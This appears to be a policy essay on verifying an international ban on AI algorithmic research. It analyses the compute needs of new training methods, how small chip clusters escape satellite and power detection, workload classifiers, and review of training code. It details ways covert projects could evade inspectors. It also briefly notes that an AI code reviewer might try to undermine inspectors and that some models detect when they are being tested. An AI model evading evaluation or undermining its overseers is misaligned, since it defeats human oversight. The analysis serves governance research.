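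American officials later defined a more useful standard than a number of visits. The CIA's *DDCI Statement before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, about a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, describes effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Under a similar standard for AI, inspectors could miss many small experiments, as long as they found any project likely to make a dangerous model possible before it succeeded.

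The condition about time is harder to meet for research than it was for weapons. A government that discovered a secret nuclear test could resume its own testing, but no response can withdraw a method that others have already copied. Daley, whose main concern is large training runs, similarly argues that if monitors find a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

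The draft treaty allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, a generous number by the standards of 1963. Inspectors could visit sites that other states suspect, with access within 24 hours. But a test-ban inspector would have had a seismic signal showing roughly where to look. A banned experiment gives off no similar signal, so even 20 visits would be of little use without a tip. The Executive Council must also approve inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet Union demanded such a veto in 1961, and the talks stalled. Scher's later catalogue suggests short-notice inspections that no state may refuse, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no state has yet used its right to request one under that convention.

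How much risk is acceptable depends on the alternative. A panel advising Kennedy's administration in 1961 said that the government should judge the risk of a nuclear test ban against the risks of its other options. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the danger of a covert project under the treaty against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Two people who agree on every fact about inspection could therefore disagree about a ban. Someone who thinks an open race would probably end in extinction should accept a ban with serious gaps, while someone who puts that risk at 1 percent might reject even a much tighter one.

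People who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also exploit this uncertainty. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study of Cold War arms control, cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Many of the officials who made that claim opposed any such ban. Defenders of a research ban could fairly ask critics what share of violations enforcers would have to catch to satisfy them, though the defenders have not named a figure themselves.

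### Whether the threat of detection deters states

According to the CIA statement, the ability to detect and respond to violations also deters them. The nuclear test moratorium gives that claim mixed support. In 1958 the nuclear powers suspended testing while they negotiated, without an agreed inspection system. The moratorium held for nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union openly announced that it was testing again, so a better chance of detection would not have deterred it. A Soviet negotiator later explained that the United States had been ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep the advantage.

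Observers disagreed about how well the Soviet Union complied with later treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification had not deterred violations and that many of them were militarily significant. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an American general's testimony that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority" of treaties. Both pieces were advocacy, and both claims could be true. A state might keep most of its agreements and break the few that block something it badly wants, and rival governments may come to want superintelligence that badly.

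To keep states from cheating, then, defenders of a ban rely more on leaders' fear of superintelligence than on detection. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their families would have no reason to build it in secret, and that governments are most likely to cheat if they see it as a strategic asset. Leaders who don't fear superintelligence might reason as Moscow did in 1961, especially if they thought a rival was ahead.

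## How much computing power a new method needs

Sceptics and defenders of a ban disagree first about how much computing power researchers need to find better methods. If the research requires large clusters, a limit on chips already prevents most of it and a ban adds little. If a few chips are enough, the ban has to be enforced in some way other than limiting chips.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (MIRI, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computing power new methods need, and Scher cites its count. Barnett listed 36 methods that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 or that DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, including methods inherited from earlier models in the two families. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. He included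 methods because the developers had used them, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs, and noted the combined speed of the hardware. Where a paper left out the details, he sometimes got them from its authors. He then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a cap. Either a cap of 8 H100s or a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, would have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

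### From the transformer to the costliest method

The transformer paper shows how small the numbers can be. Barnett estimates that all the models in it took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The team trained each of them on a single machine with eight P100s, a much older Nvidia chip. He counts an H100 as performing about 10^15 operations a second, so eight H100s would need

(4 × 10^19) ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 5,000 seconds,

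or about 1.4 hours at full speed. At a more realistic half speed, they would need just under three hours. One H100 could do the same work in less than a day.

The next table converts some of Barnett's other estimates into time on the largest undeclared cluster that the draft treaty permits. It uses the draft's figure of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second for sixteen H100s, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. That figure is generous, because chips using 16-bit arithmetic would have to run at peak speed to reach it.

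| Method | Purpose | FLOP in the original paper | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 10 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Weighs all words of a passage at once | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Tells the model where each word stands | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data around inside the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
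| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing (2024) | Spreads work evenly among parts of a model | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Sets the best ratio of model size to data | 1.05 × 10^23 | 77 days |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Multi-token prediction required the most compute of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue. So, judging by FLOP alone, sixteen H100s could have repeated the published experiments behind any one of the methods in under a year. For 24 of the methods, this would have taken about a week or less each.

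Some methods need many chips at once even though they use few operations (FLOP). Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine rearrange a calculation to make it run faster without changing the mathematical result, so their inventors could check them by running a few steps on the hardware in question instead of training a whole model. A limit on operations would not have stopped this work, but a limit of sixteen H100s would have stopped four of the nine methods, one of which used the equivalent of about 480.

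Barnett could estimate the hardware for 23 methods, and 16 of those fit within the 16-chip limit. The other seven all divide a large training run among many chips. A group with only 16 chips needs such methods less, and a state with a hidden data centre can read about them in papers that are already public. However, 16 out of 23 probably overstates the share of methods that can be developed on small clusters. Of the 13 methods with no hardware estimate, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP, so their inventors probably had larger clusters.

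A cap on total operations would constrain researchers more. Barnett also discusses giving each user a budget, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, enforced by counters on the chips or by moving computing to central providers. Sixteen H100s would use up that budget in 18 hours. The transformer experiments would still need only a small part of one month's budget, but the Chinchilla experiments would take almost nine years. The draft treaty sets no such budget for undeclared clusters, so their owners may run the chips all year.

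### Whether the requirement is growing

Barnett finds that, among methods with a measurable FLOP count, the compute used for a new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The compute that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

If the trends continued to 2028, the median new method would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The median method with a measurable FLOP count would take 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in two years. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, and they would still be only a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. This is the paper's most encouraging result for defenders of a treaty, since it suggests that chip limits could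 become more effective against research over time.

But the trend describes how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Laboratories bought many more chips in these years, and people with a large cluster tend to run large experiments on it. Barnett finds that papers with more hardware also used more FLOP. The load-balancing method in the table dates from August 2024, late in the period, yet its experiments would take sixteen H100s only two days. The growth might mean that researchers have already made the discoveries that require little compute, or only that nobody had a reason to use less. Barnett's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which lead to opposite forecasts of what would happen under a cap.

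### What the published figures leave out

Papers describe experiments that worked, but researchers also run preliminary tests and try ideas that fail, which may take far more compute. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an analysis in which Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

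Among the 27 methods with a measurable FLOP count, the median took 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, or two days on sixteen H100s. If failures and preliminary work multiplied the total by 100, the median method would take roughly 200 days, which would be slow and discouraging for a small group but possible. The transformer would still take less than three days. The third of the catalogue that used the most compute would be out of reach. Chinchilla, for example, would take 21 years.

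Other omissions make the true requirement larger. Barnett counted only the computing power used for the paper that introduced each method, but later teams often had to show that the method still worked in bigger models. He also left out the earlier research each paper built on, although a covert project could read that research without repeating it. He could not include secret methods developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those companies work at the largest scale.

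Researchers would need less compute to develop a new method if compute were scarce. All the researchers in the catalogue worked when leading laboratories had fairly abundant compute. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to methods that need less compute to develop. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but they might have needed less.

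Barnett warns against reading his results as proof that nobody can manage algorithmic progress. He thinks compute caps would have to work alongside other measures, such as laws. The catalogue gives sceptics of a ban on small-compute research narrow but important support, because someone with access to a university-sized cluster could have run the published experiments behind many of the methods that frontier developers use.

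### Gains that appear only in large runs

A list of methods does not show how much each one mattered. If only minor discoveries can be made with little compute and the important ones need large clusters, a chip limit would still prevent most progress. The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study led by Hans Gundlach, is the best evidence for that view.

The 2024 estimate of threefold yearly progress implies that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to reproduce this gain through ablation experiments, in which they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the design that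 preceded the transformer, but the team measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes.

Methods that the team did not test, such as better data, might add up to another factor of ten. That still leaves the total below 100 at small scale, far short of 22,000. The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with the run. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

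loss − floor = A × C^(−a),

where loss measures how badly a model predicts text, the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and C is training compute. A larger exponent a means that extra compute helps more. The transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. From these two numbers, it follows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

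Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. An early form of the transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the refinements since 2017 gave roughly the same saving at every size.

When extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable training run in 2023, the curves account for a total 3,360-fold gain. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected the earlier Kaplan rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes another factor of 3.7. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

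The models in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable settings, whereas frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Results for larger models are extrapolated, and the estimated total gain depends heavily on that extrapolation. When Gundlach's team held the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes accounted for most of the gain across that range. The team also tuned LSTMs less thoroughly than the field has tuned transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

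Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would hold back progress better than the threefold estimate suggests, and governments would have less need to ban research. It thinks Gundlach's study may understate how much the gains depend on scale. The team credits mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, with a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two later papers in which the saving grows with compute. One puts it at sevenfold in runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other at twentyfold in runs of 10^20 FLOP.

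This conclusion needs care because "small" means different things in the two debates. The experiments showing modest gains used runs of roughly 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s complete a run of 10^18 FLOP in about a minute and would reach the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 in nine and a half days. The owner of an undeclared cluster would therefore already get most of the benefit that the study attributes to the transformer. A treaty would take away the further growth of that benefit in runs of 10^25 FLOP and above, along with the chance to discover new methods that help only at such sizes. The safety of a sixteen-chip limit depends on how fast methods would improve within runs of 10^22 FLOP, which remains unknown.

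### Methods found on small hardware and proven on large

Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible because Barnett measured the compute used to make a discovery, while Gundlach's team measured how useful the discovery became. The transformer, for example, took little compute to discover, and its benefit grows with scale.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the transformer's early advantage from the results in the original transformer paper. The smaller version of the transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat the best earlier system for translating English into French, which had needed 7.7 × 10^19. Sixteen H100s would finish the smaller transformer's training run in three and a half minutes. The inventors could therefore see a more than twentyfold reduction in training compute without having to know how well the design would work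 in a run thousands of times larger.

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit comes in large runs. They tested several of each in two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a figure above 1 means the method needed less compute than the plain model, and a figure below 1 means it needed more.

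| Method | Class | 50 million settings | 110 million settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| These two with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that people without access to large clusters could keep improving models through compute-independent methods. Their experiment supports this conclusion for models of the size they tested. It is weaker evidence for the division into compute-independent and compute-dependent methods, because the combined saving from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The "dependent" methods improved but never beat the plain model, so the evidence that they help in large runs comes from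 elsewhere. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The lower rows of the table show an obstacle for small groups. A researcher who tried sparse attention only in the smaller model would find that it doubled the compute needed for training, and would probably drop it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise argues that limits on compute hinder the discovery of scale-dependent methods as well as their use. The history of the Chinchilla rule fits this. Kaplan's recipe came partly from experiments on models that were too small, and its error wasted a lot of compute only in larger runs. The team that corrected it used about 2,600 times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the reconstructed progress, and only the transformer took little compute to find.

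A researcher can partly overcome the obstacle by training models of several small sizes and comparing how fast they improve. Gundlach's team detected the transformer's steeper curve this way, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. But they already knew which design to test. Someone searching among hundreds of unproven ideas would have to run such comparisons many times, and some promising trends would not hold at larger sizes. The obstacle makes small-compute research less efficient and more dependent on luck, but the transformer shows that major discoveries are still possible.

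### Data, reasoning and small models in 2026

Almost all of this evidence concerns changes to the model and its training procedure, but better data may have mattered more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model recipes, one from each year between 2019 and 2025, with seven public collections of training text from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

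Patel and Han's largest runs would take sixteen H100s about ten minutes, so at least some improvements in data show up on very small hardware. This fits Ho's suspicion, in the Epoch AI essay, about the role of data. But Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to frontier models. Small models cannot absorb much, so careful selection helps them, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that model research mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, which their experiment could not capture. Measured together, the gains came to 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of threefold.

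Small runs are most useful to a covert project if their results predict larger ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested this at Meta in October 2026 (*Discovered, Not Designed*), using an AI model to propose changes to a language model with 185 million parameters. They tried each change on 2 or 5 percent of the training data, tested the promising ones on about 10 percent, and used all the data only for changes that passed. Thirteen changes met the standard for success in full training, and the best raised accuracy by 2.48 percent relative to the starting model. When the team used the same total compute to test every idea in full training, no change met the standard.

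Screening on small samples got more out of limited hardware, but the gains were modest and the "full" model was itself small. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours. If it took 5,000 hours on chips comparable to H100s, sixteen of those chips would finish it in 13 days.

The same team had less success with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and software rewards successful attempts. They searched for better training rules using models with 1.5 billion settings, then applied the best ones to a model with 3 billion. The rules seemed to help on the programming problems used to select them. But on 632 other problems, the model trained with the best candidate rule solved 23.10 percent, while the one trained with the unmodified method solved 23.26 percent.

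Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems step by step, and it has produced much of the recent progress. Barnett left out all such post-training. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend strongly on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. A model has to succeed some of the time before developers can reward success, so the technique works badly below a certain level of ability. Small models also tend to stop improving earlier than large ones.

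This may protect less than it seems to, because the lower limit applies to the ability of the starting model, and a covert group could download an open model that a company trained before the treaty and experiment on that. Scale dependence in reinforcement learning would then hinder researchers who start from the best published models much less than those who start from nothing. The draft's lower limit for post-training covers large training runs of this kind, not the short experiments that come before them.

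### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

Researchers might be able to run small experiments but not enough of them. Economists have studied how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, mainly to estimate how much AI systems could speed up AI research. The answer also determines how much a chip limit would slow human researchers who continue in secret.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort F as the product of two inputs, research compute K and the labour of researchers L:

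F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute, and the elasticity σ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, good researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, while below 1 the shortage limits even the best researchers. If σ is zero, the scarcer input alone determines the result.

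Suppose a project keeps the same researchers but has a thousandth of the compute, for example 16 chips instead of 16,000. The next table illustrates this case, giving researchers and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, first model | 33 percent |
| 1 | Neutral case | 3 percent |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | about 0.5 percent |
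| near 0 | Whitfill and Wu, second model | 0.1 percent |

With the lowest value, chip limits alone would almost be enough to enforce the ban, but with the highest, they would barely restrain a skilled team, so a government would have to act against the researchers themselves.

Whitfill and Wu used the same data to produce two very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Their first model treats this as companies replacing labour with compute, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. The price of one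 such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate becomes −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments, which suggests a very different ratio. The assumption weakens the second model most, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. The staff counts also include people who do no research.

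In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute limits research less than the pessimistic estimates imply. He points out that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, and that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

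If Gundlach's team is right, that argument is weaker, because much of the apparent progress came from larger runs rather than a steady flow of discoveries. Davidson also warns that estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. This warning also applies to the table above, which extends the formula to a thousandfold change.

Even if the second model is correct, its implications for a ban depend on what a covert project wants to build. In that model, progress depends on how many experiments a team can run at close to full size. With sixteen chips, a team that hopes to improve frontier models of 10^26 FLOP could not run even one such experiment. A team that wants the best possible model within 10^22 FLOP could run about fifty a year at full size. The chip limit would therefore severely hold back the first team, but the second would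 have a workable research programme aimed at the systems that escape monitoring.

The dispute was still open in October 2026. Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute might hold back AI progress but does not model it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes ways to settle the dispute, including studies at several scales and experiments that randomly assign researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve. To inform a treaty, some of those amounts would have to be as small as sixteen chips.

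## Whether inspectors can find small clusters or catch new methods in use

A team with sixteen chips can run a useful research programme, so a limit on chips will not enforce a ban by itself. Inspectors could also try to find these small clusters. If they can't, they might still catch a new method later, when someone uses it to train a large model, because training usually takes far more hardware than discovering the method.

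In their analysis of the search for hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control every group of chips large enough to break an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: preventing forbidden work on chips they know about, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding chips that owners have hidden. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the enforcement breaking point, the cluster size below which the available methods stop working.

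They found no such size for chips that inspectors already know about. Inspectors monitor each of these chips individually, so a lower threshold creates more work, but the method still works. If doubts remain, they can have the building's power cut. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track every chip from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production.

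Smaller clusters of hidden chips are harder to find because their sites look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have more such buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Yet the eight proposed international agreements they reviewed deal mainly with chips inspectors already know about.

### What a cluster looks like from outside

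A cluster equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

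A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and is cooled by a type of unit that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. The table adds the two small clusters that matter most for algorithmic research, assuming roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Its last column shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft treaty's prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP, using the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

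| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | about 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |
| 8 | about 8 kW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years |

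Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, and at that level they are hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts may come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

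The best direct test used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, because a program that could find half of all such sites would miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that a greater effort or an intelligence agency might find smaller sites.

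Better satellite images are unlikely to help inspectors find clusters as small as eight H100s. Satellites can reliably spot clusters of 10,000, but eight draw only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable", meaning that he knows of no way to find all of them reliably, though he did not study the question in depth. The draft treaty allows undeclared clusters of this size, so an inspector who found one would still need to learn what its owner had been running.

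Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide clusters. If a state conceals its sites, they cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with inspections, news reports and the records of companies that supply data centres. It also predicts that physical searches would have limited success against well-hidden sites with strong security.

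Inspectors could also use ownership records to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips without a known owner. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a million chips could be split into 62,500 clusters of sixteen, and the draft treaty allows only 20 inspections a year in each country. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop this stock from growing, but a small group needs so few chips that it could get enough from those lost in transit.

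Other proposals set their limits higher. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and require licenses for those above 10^17, or about 100 H100s. Satellites could help enforce the ban but not the licensing rule.

### Catching a method when someone scales it up

Defenders of a research ban accept that inspectors will miss small experiments. But they argue that people running a covert project will eventually want to train a large model, and that nearly all large clusters will be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the training code on those clusters for new methods.

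Suppose a small group finds a better training method on hidden chips and then asks to use a declared cluster. The group has to submit all the code for its training run. Software compares the methods in that code with a record of methods known before the ban. Known methods pass, as do new ones irrelevant to frontier AI, such as a technique that helps only with medical scans. The software refers anything else to a human inspector, who can refuse the run and ask where the method came from. A relevant new method is evidence that someone has done banned research, even if no inspector saw the experiments.

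The review works no matter how little hardware was used to discover a method. It should work best against methods whose gains grow with the size of the run, because their inventors have the most to gain from a large cluster. Sixteen hidden H100s would need two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, while a declared cluster of 10,000 could do it in little more than a day. Because the review denies violators that speed, they also have less reason to look for new methods.

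The draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and apply the review to those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would go unreviewed even on declared clusters, although one near the 10^22 limit would take sixteen H100s a week. Scher's proposal also allows for reviewing all training on monitored clusters. That would cover the smaller runs, but inspectors would then have to check every student's experiment as well as the large runs.

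### What the review would need

A record of known methods drawn only from published papers would be incomplete, because leading companies keep some of their methods secret. A company using an old secret method would then look like a violator, and a company that had made a banned discovery could claim to have had the method all along. Companies could solve this by depositing their secret methods with inspectors when the ban begins, but that would put every leading company's best methods in one place. Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

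Someone would also have to decide what counts as a new method. The transformer would have been easy to recognise as one, but a small efficiency gain from correcting an error or choosing a better setting might look like routine maintenance. A reviewer strict enough to catch these gains would also hold up ordinary engineering, and a lenient one would let them accumulate.

A review of code could miss improvements in training data, which may account for much of recent progress. Scher suggests reviewing the data separately, for example by checking it against a limit on the amount of AI-generated text. Inspectors would first need proof that a developer had used the data it submitted. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher says these methods need more work before anyone can rely on them.

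Because of the volume of code, AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them. An automated reviewer could tell foreign inspectors only whether the code broke the rules, without revealing a company's secrets. But governments would need to know that the review took place every time, that the reviewing system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not trying to undermine the inspectors.

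Inspectors must also confirm that the cluster ran the code they had approved. MIRI describes a method in which data centres log what their chips do, and a fraction of the work is then repeated on hardware that both sides trust. If the results differed, the developer would have to explain why.

Inspectors could also test finished models and investigate any that performed much better than their declared computing power and methods could explain. But such a result would not prove a violation. Scher notes that researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

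### Telling a banned experiment from permitted work

Inspectors might also catch the experiment itself if someone runs it on a declared cluster. They could use workload classification, which infers what chips are doing from signs such as power use and memory traffic, without reading the code. Cloud companies already offer similar tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

Classifiers are fairly good at telling training from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each setting should change, then update the settings. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals once a second from sensors built into Nvidia chips. Their classifier told training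 from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, falling to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97 percent with an external probe whose readings the chip's owner cannot falsify through software. They tested only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to every chip they monitored this way.

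Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. If ten of 10,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, the classifier would probably catch all ten but also flag about 300 harmless jobs.

Banned experiments are much harder to distinguish from permitted training, because both run the same forward, backward and update steps. Scher therefore expects most realistic definitions of banned research to be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity.

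Small experiments can also go unnoticed among larger jobs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96 percent of large training runs when nothing was done to conceal them, but each of those runs used 90 percent of the available power. They treated smaller runs, each using 1.25 percent, as background. In a 10,000-chip data centre, that is about 125 chips, many times more than an eight-chip experiment uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much hidden computation a machine could be doing.

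Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check whether a chip was doing its declared work, rather than whether it was training. A monitor compared the chip's electric current with recordings from permitted activities and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The study used one chip and one small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the monitor.

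An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Inspectors must also record every permitted activity beforehand, under conditions they control, because a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of failure. The monitor suits a data centre that only runs existing models for customers, where no training should happen. A university laboratory that trains different models every week would need a new recording for each kind of work, and a banned experiment could still resemble a permitted one.

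### How long large clusters remain necessary

None of these checks can detect a method that its inventors use only on hidden chips, as Scher acknowledges. Leaving a cluster of 100 H100s undeclared would be illegal, but such a cluster has no distinctive appearance and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in four months. The defenders' reply therefore depends on chip tracking and informants to find clusters that are too small for satellites to spot but large enough to train a substantial model.

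A violator might also try to link many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a threat the draft treaty had not sufficiently addressed. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s, to the definition of a cluster that owners must declare. MIRI estimates from a simulation that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who visited them might report it. This protection weakens as methods improve, because a smaller training run would need fewer sites and people.

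The time available depends on how quickly compute requirements fall. If a model takes 10,000 H100s today, and methods cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, the number of years until it takes only n chips is

ln(10,000 / n) / ln g.

The next table applies this to some of the estimated rates of progress, keeping the length of the training run the same.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Until 1,000 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
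|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.8 years |
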